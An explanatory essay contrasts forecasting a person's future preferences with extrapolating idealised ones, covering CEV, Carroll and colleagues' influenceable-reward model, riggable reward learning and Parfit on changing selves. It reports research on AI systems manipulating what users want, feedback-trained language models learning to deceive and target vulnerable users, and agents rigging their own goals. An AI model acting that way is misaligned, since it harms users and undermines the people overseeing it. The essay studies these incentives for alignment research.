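# Extrapolating a person's preferences versus simulating their future self

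## Forecasts, extrapolations and simulations of a person

Value learning is the attempt to have an artificial intelligence infer what people value from evidence, instead of giving it a fixed list of goals. The evidence may be a person's choices, their ratings of the help they get, their own statements or, in the more speculative proposals, a detailed model of their mind. Value learning is attractive because goals that people write by hand tend to leave out much of what they care about. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, gives the example of a machine Bill Hibbard proposed in 2001, which would produce as many signs of human happiness as possible, judged by faces, voices and body language. A sufficiently capable machine with that goal would do best by manufacturing huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures that mimic happy people.

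Learning a person's values from evidence is difficult because people make mistakes and change their minds. An AI that is to act on those values could rely on a forecast, which predicts what the person will actually want at a later time, given what happens to them until then. Alternatively, it could rely on an extrapolation, which works out what the person would want under stated improvements, such as more knowledge or more time to think, whether or not these ever occur. An extrapolation therefore describes an idealised self who may never exist, rather than the person's actual future self.

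### Why present choices are weak evidence

The most direct form of value learning assumes that if a person picks one thing over another, the first matters more to them. De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about far more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest from a small sample. The sample is also of poor quality, because not every choice is sound.

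People often make choices based on false information. Soares imagines an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The AI could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, use the savings to improve the operator's life, and report that the friend is safe. An operator who trusts the report may well prefer the second outcome, and a system that learns from this preference learns that the operator welcomes betrayal. Hardly anyone would keep that preference after seeing what happened to the friend.

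Choices can also contradict each other. The entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ranking of the three toppings fits all three choices. Behavioural economists have produced circular preferences like these in experiments, for instance by arranging three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. To help the person choosing a pizza, one could offer all three toppings at once and see which they take, or work out what they would ask for if they knew their preferences were circular. The choices alone do not determine which remedy is right, and the second is already a small extrapolation.

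People's answers to the same question can also change over time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, including years on the waiting list, dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, including six pairs that appeared twice in every session, with the order of presentation shuffled. The 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks, changed their answer to the same pair around 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average. They did so most often when the pair involved many trade-offs.

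Some of this looks like learning and some like noise. Many participants relied more and more on the feature that already mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they thought about kidneys, or getting tired and taking a shortcut, and Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices. Other participants kept shifting the weight they gave to different features. Predictive models' error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable than for stable participants. The researchers leave open whether an AI should align with the earlier preference, the later one or neither. Two weeks is a short time, and the participants were lay people judging invented cases. One would expect larger changes over years.

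Approval of an AI's help is not a safe substitute for choices either. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations on Claude.ai, the chat service of the AI company Anthropic, that could distort a user's beliefs, lead the user to hand over moral judgments, or have the AI make decisions that ought to express the user's own values. Among the conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for these effects got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may simply want to defer to an adviser. The ratings don't show whether a user wanted this or made a mistake they have yet to notice.

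### Fred and the two boxes

The best-known illustration of the gap between what people choose and what they want comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asks the reader to imagine Fred, who wants a diamond. There are two boxes, A and B, and only one of them contains it. Fred guesses A and asks for box A. His helper knows that the diamond is in box B. Handing over box A would do exactly what Fred said, and yet it does not seem to help him. Yudkowsky describes what goes wrong in four ways, which in paraphrase run:

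1. Fred was disappointed when he opened box A, and box B would have made him happier.
2. One can predict that Fred will look back on choosing A and wish he had chosen B, whereas B would leave him content.
3. What Fred wanted was the box with the diamond in it, and he picked A only because he guessed that it was the one.
4. Had Fred known where the diamond was, he would have picked B.

Yudkowsky offers these as ways of stating a single problem, and in this story all four favour box B, but they depend on different facts. Descriptions 1 and 2 forecast Fred's disappointment and regret after he opens the box, which anyone could check by giving him the box and waiting. Descriptions 3 and 4 are extrapolations from Fred at the moment of asking, and concern what he was after and what he would have chosen if he had known one more fact.

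Suppose instead that box A contains a good glass imitation, and that Fred never has it examined and goes home delighted. Descriptions 1 and 2 are now false, since he feels no disappointment and will never wish he had chosen otherwise. Descriptions 3 and 4 are still true, because Fred wanted a diamond, does not have one, and would have taken the other box if he had known the relevant fact.

Yudkowsky uses the word "decision" for Fred's request for box A, and "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Knowing Fred's volition does not settle what the helper should do. The helper could explain the mistake, open both boxes, hand over box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let Fred make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

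### The two targets in notation

Write M for the person's present mind. Let π be the AI's policy, meaning the rule that determines what the AI does in each situation, and let t be a date. A forecast is then a function of three things:

F(M, π, t) = what the person will want at date t if the AI follows policy π until then.

An extrapolation needs a reflection procedure, R: the specified improvements, their order and their duration, by which the calculation gets from the present person to the idealised self. It is a function of two things:

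E(M, R) = what the person would want after going through R.

For Fred, R has a single step, in which he learns which box holds the diamond. He then wants box B. A richer procedure might add a year of thought or a long course of moral argument, and its steps would have to be specified in detail. Either function may return probabilities for several answers instead of a single answer, because chance events affect what people come to want and because some reflections could lead to more than one conclusion.

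The policy π appears in the forecast but not in the extrapolation. An AI whose objective is to satisfy whatever the person wants at date t can raise its score by improving the person's situation or by changing the person. It therefore has a reason to change what people want so that they become easier to satisfy, which we can call an influence incentive. Soares raised this problem for systems that act on a model of their operator. A partial repair is to use a no-influence baseline, F(M, π₀, t), where π₀ is a policy under which the AI does not act on the person.

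Even that baseline differs from an extrapolation. Arbital considers telling an AI to predict what civilisations would think in a thousand years and to act on the result. If the AI didn't interfere, people might by then have tampered with their own brains and accidentally put themselves into permanent bliss. A correct forecast would have to include that accident, whereas an extrapolation includes only the changes that its reflection procedure allows. Arbital suggests allowing changes of belief that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better.

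The extrapolation also depends on the mind it starts from. An entry on extrapolated volition as a moral theory at LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI, illustrates this with a pill that makes whoever takes it want to kill people. A forecast of the person's wishes after the pill includes killing, but the extrapolation E(M, R) does not change, because M is the mind before the pill. This protection lasts only as long as the AI keeps M fixed. If it ran the calculation again from the altered mind, the pill would affect the result.

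The terms writers use do not always show which function they have in mind. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how preferences shift as people interact with AI, uses "reflective endorsement" for how much a person, at a later time T, still supports the course their life has taken. This quantity is of the forecast type, despite sounding like an extrapolation, because the person judges by the preferences they have at T, however they came by them.

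The most prominent extrapolation is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the proposal for which Yudkowsky wrote the story of Fred. CEV extends the idea from one person to everybody: an AI should act on what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they hope to be and had grown up further together. In a remark quoted in LessWrong's CEV entry, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" restricts the AI to acting on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that agree, and doesn't promise that all of them will. Arbital's example is that almost everyone, on reflection, would object to an AI turning them into paperclips, but they might still disagree about pizza toppings, in which case the AI should prevent the paperclips and leave the pizza alone. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting procedure that people's extrapolated wishes could then replace with something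 better, and Arbital presents it as a goal for a very advanced AI but a poor choice for the first one anybody builds. Later writers have accepted Yudkowsky's account of the problem more readily than his solution. *Positive Alignment* (2026) names CEV as an antecedent but does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a single coherent endpoint.

### Simulation as a method

A simulation runs a model of a person step by step to see what it does. It is one way of computing the forecast or the extrapolation, rather than a third option next to them. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on specifying goals for AI, separates defining the behaviour we want from computing it, and allows a definition to assume infinite computing power. F and E are definitions in this sense, and neither mentions simulation.

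Yudkowsky describes a person who has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events that are random, unknown or too complicated to calculate. To estimate that chance by simulation, an AI would run its model of the person through tomorrow many times, vary the chance events, and count the runs in which the simulated person wants a banana. The runs have to resemble the day the person will actually have.

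In a simulated extrapolation, the AI would run the same kind of model through events that nobody expects to happen. When a reader asked how one "extrapolates" a person, Yudkowsky described an idealised procedure: inserting new knowledge into the mind, having the person sit and think for a year, and watching what their opinion would be after fifty years of growing up. The person never has to live through that year or those decades, which are steps in R.

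Many extrapolations need no simulation. In an example from Arbital, a friend asks you for orange juice, but the refrigerator contains only lemonade. You bring the lemonade, assuming your friend would want it if they knew what was in the refrigerator. You infer this from one fact and an ordinary understanding of your friend. Yudkowsky makes the same observation about Fred, noting that the Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the real one that we skip the intermediate step and just say that he wants box B. Some forecasts need no simulation either, such as the prediction that an empty box will disappoint Fred.

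Some shortcuts fall between a quick guess and a full simulation. Soares discusses a system that searches for moral arguments that would bring its operators to a stable view, instead of simulating their whole reflection. The target is still the operators' considered view, but the search adds a source of error because the most persuasive arguments may be invalid. Yudkowsky thought a rough statistical model of humanity might be enough when the only question was what most people would agree on.

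Part of the confusion between targets and methods goes back to the 2004 essay. Yudkowsky uses the example of someone wanting a banana tomorrow to show how an *extrapolated* volition can be uncertain, but what someone will want tomorrow is a forecast. His example of fifty years of growing up could also be read as a prediction. It is one if the model simulates the fifty years the person will actually live, but not if it simulates fifty years specified by a reflection procedure.

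### Where the answers agree and where they part

Sharma and colleagues, who analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations with a privacy-preserving tool, found examples of both outcomes. In about 50 instances, people sent messages that the AI had drafted or coached to romantic interests, relatives or former partners. Many immediately regretted it, telling the AI that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. A good forecast made beforehand would have predicted the regret. An extrapolation would very probably have counted against sending the message if it assumed the person knew how the message would read and how the recipient would take it. Here an AI could use either target and hold back the draft.

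In another group of about 50 instances, users came to believe elaborate falsehoods that the AI had confirmed, such as coordinated surveillance by intelligence agencies, and acted on them. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and the consequences included financial losses and legal jeopardy. Most kept their beliefs and expressed no regret. A forecast of what these users would want at the end of the conversation would include no complaints, so an AI that followed it would have no reason to act differently. An extrapolation that corrects only the false belief about surveillance gives a different result, since hardly anyone wants to leave a partner over a plot they know is imaginary.

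Such cases were very rare in the data, and the descriptions come from automated summaries of groups of conversations. The method could also detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Some of the believers may have recognized the delusion months later, and a forecast for that date would then have included their regret. Whether a forecast includes the harm can therefore depend on the choice of t. The extrapolation has no date, and its answer would have been available before the user acted.

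## What happens when an AI serves the future self it forecasts

An AI that acted only on what people want today would also act on their mistakes. In Arbital's example, ancient Greeks tell a superintelligence to bring about glorious deaths in battle. Acting on a forecast of what people will think in a thousand years would at least take moral progress into account. But what people come to think depends partly on what the AI does, so the AI would be shaping the views it was supposed to follow. Even if the AI did nothing, an accident like the one that ends in permanent bliss could still change those views.

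The forecast F(M, π, t) is flawed because the AI affects the answer. The bliss accident is a flaw even in the no-influence baseline, F(M, π₀, t). Both problems can arise within a month, not only over a thousand years, if a system talks to people every day or picks what they read.

### A model in which preferences change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes these worries. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The usual description of such a task lists the possible situations, the available actions, how each action leads from one situation to the next, and one fixed reward function that gives every step a number. Carroll and colleagues add a person whose cognitive state, θ, can change. This state covers anything that affects how the person judges the AI's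 actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, and an action can change θ as well as the outside situation. The same step can therefore get a different reward on Friday than on Monday if the person's cognitive state has changed in between.

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose AI can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob assigns a reward of 10 to each step in which the AI leaves him alone and −100 to each step in which it shows him conspiracy theories. Seeing them once makes him a believer, who assigns −100 to being left alone and 100 to seeing more. If the AI stops showing them, he returns to his natural state. No policy is best under both reward functions, because Bob wants never to be shown conspiracy theories when he is in his natural state but always to be shown them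 once he believes. They call cases like this normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the AI maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 = 0, while leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, so the AI does better by converting him, and every further step widens the gap. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people with two possible reward functions and a one-way switch between them. An AI that looks far enough ahead will cause the switch if the average reward per step it can get afterwards is higher than the best average it can get without the switch.

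Saying that the AI influenced Bob requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, written π₀ here. A policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states they pass through, relative to π₀. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. This definition is broader than the sense used so far, because it also counts changes that are side effects and changes that make the person harder to satisfy.

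### Eight objectives compared

Any objective for Bob's AI has to specify which version of Bob rates each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing and test them on several invented people, including Derek, who is adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. He does nothing to pursue it, but his AI could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and rates each step at −10.

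| Objective | Whose ratings count | What the AI does with Bob | What the AI does with Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for every step | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, for every step | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
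| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each step without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not influence them | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designer picks as correct | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
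| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become, none of whom may do worse than under inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Final reward is the simplest way to serve the actual future self, and it gives the AI the strongest incentive to influence the person. Converting Bob is then worthwhile even if the AI looks only one step ahead, because converted Bob rates the step that converted him at 100, while unconverted Bob would have rated being left alone at 10. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles the standard way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them. A chatbot can win such comparisons by flattering the reader or hiding information.

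Scoring by the initial self instead also fails, in two ways. First, if Bob is already a believer when the AI first encounters him, the AI will keep him one and will convert him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Second, satisfying a person's present preferences can change them. Derek's present ambition is to be a poet, and an AI that serves it will make him into someone who hates the result.

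Natural shifts reward turns the no-influence baseline into an objective. It gives the right result for Bob but the wrong one for Derek. Without influence, Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet, and by the ratings of that uninfluenced Derek, the AI should make him one. Constrained real-time reward avoids this by forbidding all influence, but in most of the examples it allows only inaction. ParetoUD (Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable) permits influence as long as every reachable self rates the whole policy at least as highly as inaction. When the selves disagree as sharply as Bob's do, only inaction meets this condition.

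Shortening the AI's planning horizon protects Bob, since changing a person often takes time and brings reward late, but it harms a reader Carroll and colleagues also describe. The reader's feed offers clickbait, which earns a higher rating at once but leaves the reader disillusioned and lowers every later rating. An AI that looks one step ahead picks the clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it until close to the end. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

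Extrapolation appears in the table as a privileged reward, and Carroll and colleagues list CEV there by name. They don't object to optimising a well-chosen reward function, but choosing one requires a judgement that the model cannot provide. In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but when she has energy she wants to be nudged every time, even when she is tired. Her case has the same numbers as Bob's, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. A formula that uses only the numbers must give the same answer for both, so those people would think it wrong about at least one. Carroll and colleagues accept in principle that the model should include whatever makes the two cases different, but they doubt that anyone could elicit all of it in practice.

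Poor prediction does not cause these failures, because the model assumes that the AI knows every reward function the person could have and exactly how its actions change which one they have. Better forecasts would make an AI that maximises final reward more effective at converting Bob.

### Learning processes that the learner can rig

A real system would have to learn what people want while it acts on them, which gives it another way to choose its own target. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever that parent says as its goal. The reward is 10 for being a banker and 1 for being a doctor. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it gets the most reward by asking its mother. The child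 then chooses its own goal by choosing which parent to ask, even though it appears to be learning that goal.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the reward function that the agent can expect to end up with depends on the agent's policy. The safest kind of process is *uninfluenceable*, which means that facts about the world fix the right reward function and the agent's actions can only reveal them. Write μ for a possible world, h for everything the agent has done and seen, and R for a reward function. An uninfluenceable process then has the form

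P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

The agent finds out from its experience which world it is in, and that world determines the goal. If the child's parents always agree, asking either of them counts as learning in this sense.

A process can pass the test for rigging and still allow manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides which side it plays, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent may change its goal to a win for the opposing side. A win for White and a win for Black are each still the goal with probability one half, so on average the agent has rigged nothing. It will make the change anyway, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every process that is unriggable on average has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward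 function, if the set of possible worlds is rich enough. In the chess example, the counterpart can have odd goals, such as mixtures of winning and losing.

They also ran the career example as a small computer game. An agent moves around a grid of 12 squares that holds money, a stethoscope and the two parents, and each move lowers its score by 0.1. One version of the agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it visits first. A "counterfactual" version uses the answer it would have got by going straight to the mother, whether or not it does so. They trained each agent 1,000 times in each setting.

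- When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the ordinary agent walked to the mother and back before taking the money, for a score of 9.5. The counterfactual agent went straight to the money and scored 9.9. The detour was a waste by either career's standard.
- When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary agent asked neither. It stayed officially undecided and took the money, which gave it a score of 4.9 by its own reckoning and −0.1 by the doctor's standard. The counterfactual agent took the stethoscope and scored 0.9.
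- When the parents' answers were independent and unknown, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 but got 2.45 by the mother's standard, against 5.0 for the counterfactual agent.

The researchers decided in advance that the mother's answer was correct, and some of the counterfactual agent's advantage comes from that decision. The second result does not depend on it, since both parents would have given the same answer. That result is also the most relevant to value learning, because an assistant that predicts a user would say "stop recommending these videos" has an incentive not to ask if its objective rewards it for acting on what people have told it so far.

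By this test, a forecast that includes the AI's own policy is riggable, but the no-influence baseline and an extrapolation from a fixed record of the person's present mind are not.

### A worked example: reading and scrolling

This example and its numbers are invented. A woman today values an evening of reading at 1.0 and an evening of scrolling on her phone at 0.6. If her AI nudges her towards scrolling for a month, she will value reading at 0.2 and scrolling at 2.0. If it leaves her alone, other media will still change her values, to 0.4 for reading and 1.5 for scrolling. The AI chooses whether to nudge her and then, after the month is over, how she spends an evening. If she went through a reflection procedure, she would judge reading to be the better way to spend that evening.

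| Who scores the evening | Reading | Scrolling | What the AI provides | Does nudging raise the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her present self | 1.0 | 0.6 | Reading | No |
| The self its policy produces, if nudged | 0.2 | 2.0 | Scrolling | Yes, from 1.5 to 2.0 |
| The self its policy produces, if left alone | 0.4 | 1.5 | Scrolling | (as above) |
| The no-influence baseline | 0.4 | 1.5 | Scrolling | No |
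| The stipulated reflective judgement | Better | Worse | Reading | No |

An AI that serves the self its policy produces will nudge her, because nudging adds 0.5 points to every later evening. The month of nudging may itself lose points. Suppose it replaces 30 evenings of reading with scrolling, at a loss of 0.4 each, and her tastes shift only at the end. The loss is then 12 points, which the later gains make up in 24 evenings. Nudging therefore gives a higher total for any system that plans more than a couple of months ahead.

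The calculation puts 2.0 from one self and 1.5 from another on the same scale, and Carroll and colleagues note that such comparisons are contested. A defender of the nudging could say that she is better off if the numbers are right. Carroll and colleagues point out that giving her present self's objection a number large enough to outweigh the later gains wouldn't settle the matter, because her later self could raise its number in reply, and so on without end. Whether the later self's enjoyment has authority and whether the AI has a reason to produce it are separate questions.

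The baseline removes that reason, but the AI still provides scrolling because other companies' products have already changed her. An objective that uses the baseline protects her only from changes that her own AI would cause.

The results change again if she picks her own evenings and the AI can only influence her. By her present values, an evening of scrolling scores 0.6 and an evening of reading scores 1.0. She will scroll whether the AI nudges her or leaves her alone, so an AI that serves her present self has a reason to shield her from other media to keep her tastes as they are, which is reward lock-in on a small scale. An AI that serves the reflective judgement also has a reason to keep her reading, or to make her love it.

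Even scoring by the baseline values, the ones she would have if left alone, can reward nudging once she chooses for herself. Suppose she would scroll on 80 per cent of evenings if left alone and on 95 per cent if nudged. By the baseline values, leaving her alone scores 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.28 per evening, and nudging scores 0.95 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 1.45. Because the baseline is fixed, the AI cannot gain by changing how the evenings are scored, but it can still gain by changing her so that she more often does what the baseline values favour. ParetoUD would not help her to read either. Switching from scrolling to reading gains 0.4 by her present values but loses 1.1 by the baseline values, so it fails the requirement that no reachable self does worse.

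### Evidence that AI systems change what people want

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or articles that a site shows each user, offer the closest parallel to this example. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper by Carroll, Dragan and two co-authors, compared recommenders trained with and without a penalty for shifting users' preferences. It used simulated users whose preferences a model had to infer from their histories. The recommender without the penalty scored higher when judged by the preferences that each recommender had induced (7.49 against 5.28). It scored lower when judged by the preferences users had started with (−0.08 against 6.21), and also when judged by the preferences they would have had under a recommender that picked items at random, a stand-in for the no-influence baseline (−1.09 against 4.57).

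A developer who looked only at how well each recommender satisfied the users as they ended up would have chosen the one that was worse by both other measures. But the designers of a simulation specify how its users change, so these figures provide little evidence of how much a real feed changes real people.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) tested the same incentive on language models. They used reinforcement learning to train the models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up, in settings that resembled practical uses of a chatbot. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A random sample of 100 conversations would therefore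 be expected to include only about two with vulnerable users. The researchers again built the vulnerability into the simulated users, so the result shows what training on such feedback can produce but doesn't establish how many real people are vulnerable.

Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Claude.ai conversations provides some of the evidence from real users that the simulations lack. Users were more likely than usual to approve of conversations that could distort their beliefs or replace their own judgement. Together with Williams and Carroll's result, this gives good reason to expect that a company training a chatbot directly on such ratings would reward some conversations it shouldn't. However, Sharma and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, and they had no comparison group of similar people who had not used the AI.

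Measuring how much an AI changed people's values requires a comparison group. People's answers shift between sessions anyway, as they did in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study, so surveying chatbot users twice would show changes even if the chatbot had no effect. A better design would randomly assign some people a chatbot and others none, and ask both groups about their values before and after. The difference between the groups would estimate the AI's influence, and the group without the chatbot would show the no-influence baseline in practice.

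### How far the no-influence baseline can go

Much of the baseline's appeal is that it can be measured. A company can withhold a product from a random group of people and see what they come to want, but it cannot observe an idealised self. The baseline also lets people change, so it would not have held the Greeks to wanting glorious deaths. And it needs no theory of which changes are improvements, whereas every reflection procedure contains one.

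Armstrong and colleagues add an argument from incentives. If a new AI is told to maximise the reward function that someone will write down and put in an envelope an hour from now, it can write its own and put that in the envelope. If it is instead told to maximise what someone *would have* written in an hour's time had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by doing this, because its message carries no information about what would otherwise have been there. They show that the same construction makes any riggable learning process uninfluenceable, once the designer has fixed a default policy. This is a substantial protection when the main danger of a system is that it will reshape its users to suit itself.

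But the designer has to choose the default policy. For a personal assistant, the default can be to stay switched off, but a news feed has to show something. The 2022 recommender study used random recommendations. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default, reasoning that a site ranking items by users' votes would show it anyway, though they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. Each default implies different baseline preferences and so a different target.

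The difficulty grows with the number of systems. If two companies' feeds both push the woman towards scrolling, each company can correctly report that she would have ended up scrolling without its product, because the other feed would have had the same effect. Each AI then passes its own test while serving a taste that AI systems created. A baseline without either system would fix this case. But as AI becomes part of schools, workplaces and friendships, it becomes harder to describe a world without AI and to estimate what people would have preferred in it.

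An AI that kept strictly to the baseline would also give up benefits that people seek out. People who hire a tutor or see a therapist usually hope to come away thinking differently, and Carroll and colleagues observe that influence may be the main point of educational assistants and therapy chatbots. If a year of lessons gave someone a love of mathematics, the AI would still be scored against the baseline, meaning the tastes that person would have had without the lessons.

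For the same reason, an AI that follows the baseline can stop listening to the person it serves. After a month, the woman may say that she has thought it over and wants to read. The AI has to disregard this if she would not have said it without the AI, even if the AI changed her mind only by giving her accurate information. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, writing that a learning process that lets people modify it while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The designers of a process that nobody can rig therefore have to settle a great deal in advance.

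### The same loop in coherent extrapolated volition

An extrapolation that starts from a fixed mind avoids the influence problem only if its reflection procedure uses no forecast of the future that the AI will shape. CEV does use one. Yudkowsky wanted it to predict whether present choices threaten things that people will later value, so that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". But what people later value depends on what the AI does, which depends on the output of CEV. Yudkowsky noticed this circularity in 2004 and wrote that he was still working on the order of evaluation, to prevent an infinite recursion.

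One of Yudkowsky's examples shows how such a calculation can fail to reach a stable answer. If you got a banana tomorrow, you would not want it, but if you didn't get one, you would complain that you had wanted it. An AI that forecasts you will have a banana should therefore withhold it, and one that forecasts you won't should provide it, so neither policy fits the wishes it leads to. Yudkowsky calls this self-contradiction "muddle", and he wanted muddled wishes to carry less weight.

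Bob has the opposite problem, since two policies would each lead him to want that policy. If the AI leaves him alone, he wants it to leave him alone, and if it shows him conspiracy theories, he wants more of them. To avoid circular definitions, Yudkowsky allowed an evaluation to repeat until it reaches a steady state, but not to presuppose its own result. For example, you can ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, but not what definition you would choose if you were wiser. For Bob, however, repetition settles on whichever policy it started with. Asking what he would want if he knew more could decide between the two policies, because learning that the conspiracies are false would presumably end his taste for them. No such correction settles the matter for the woman who scrolls, since she may already have all her facts right.

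## Whether the future self's preferences should count

Even if the forecast of the woman's taste for scrolling is accurate and her AI did nothing to create that taste, someone still has to decide whether the taste is a reason to provide more scrolling.

### The person who will live with the result

The best argument for counting the actual future self's preferences is that this self, unlike the idealised one, will exist and experience the outcome. If the evening goes badly, the woman's actual future self will be the one who is bored.

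Concern for this later person is a large part of what philosophers have meant by prudence. Sidgwick (1907) thought it self-evident that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". He allowed people to prefer a present good because it is more certain, and to care more about a week ten years away if they will then have greater means or capacities for happiness. He ruled out caring less about a moment merely because it comes later. Nagel's *The possibility of altruism* (1970) bases the same requirement on the idea that the present is only one time among others.

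In some cases the future self's preferences plainly should count. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a free trip at ninety to a theme park full of frightening rides if he pays in an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety. His present taste has almost no bearing on whether he should pay, because he will be ninety when he takes the trip.

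But Sidgwick's principle only forbids discounting a later good because of its date. It leaves open whether the later self always benefits from getting what they want, and whether a later preference could deserve less weight for some other reason, such as fraud or brain injury. Erik's case is easy because only his enjoyment is at stake. People also have preferences about how land should be shared or what kind of person to be, and these rest on judgements about what is worth wanting.

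### Ideals that the present person rejects

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) takes an example of this kind from Nagel. A young man values spontaneity, risk and strong emotions, and expects that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. If he must give equal weight to all his present and future desires, he should hesitate to sign a petition that might embarrass his conservative middle-aged self. Parfit thinks this cannot be right, since the young man would be giving the same weight to what he believes is justified and what he believes is contemptible.

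Parfit compares ideals with beliefs. A person can say "this is true, but I may stop believing it", but can't honestly say "this is true, but I don't now believe it". Similarly, people have to act on the ideals they now accept, even when they expect to lose them. Expecting to grow wiser doesn't change this, because someone who can predict a particular change of mind and thinks the later view better justified has in effect changed his mind already. He might also expect to grow less wise, and Parfit gives the example of the many poets who choose worse poems for each new edition of their selected works.

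Parfit also asks why the future should count in full if the past does not. Between the ages of 7 and 24, he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this whether or not the desire would last. He later lost the desire without thinking any less of poetry. Few people would say he now has a strong reason to write poems. But if a desire can give us less reason to act because it is past, then it matters when someone has a desire, and we need a further argument for giving future desires the same weight as present ones. An AI that satisfies whatever the person will want at date *t* raises this question because it ignores what they want at every other date.

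Parfit takes seriously the sceptical reply that it seems arrogant to assume one's present ideals happen to be the best ones. However, this doubt supports giving equal weight to everyone who is as likely to be right, including strangers, and gives no special standing to one's own future selves.

These arguments concern people deciding for themselves. An AI that acts for the young man holds neither his present nor his future ideals, so it can't justify favouring the present ones by believing in them, and it needs some account of whom it is serving.

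### The pill, heroin and the Russian

Some later preferences seem to deserve no weight at all. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes a pill that makes whoever takes it want to murder children and think it *right* to do so. If later approval were enough, a person could reason that the pill is good because, although it will make them a murderer, it will also make murder right. Arbital compares this with a pill that changes how many apples you think are on a table without changing how many there are. On Arbital's theory, the murder pill likewise changes what you think is right without changing what is right.

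Yudkowsky says much the same about heroin. If he became addicted, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that predictable craving as a reason to supply it. He would rather the AI evaluate his possible future experiences by his present values. Those values include some concern that his later desires be satisfied, so under this proposal his future self's preferences still count, but only as much as his present self cares about them.

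Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind, and to regard the man who asks her as "his corrupted later self". In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to revoke the document.

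The wife is in much the same position as an AI whose user gave it one instruction at 25 and the opposite one at 50. Normally the later instruction takes precedence. In Parfit's example, a general orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to ignore any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The later request doesn't take precedence when a smoker who has asked a friend never to give him cigarettes begs for one, because addiction clouds his judgement. Parfit stipulates that nothing clouds the husband's judgement, so the wife can hold herself bound only if she thinks that, in some sense, he is not the man she promised. She may feel that the young man she married no longer exists, so nobody can release her from her promise to him.

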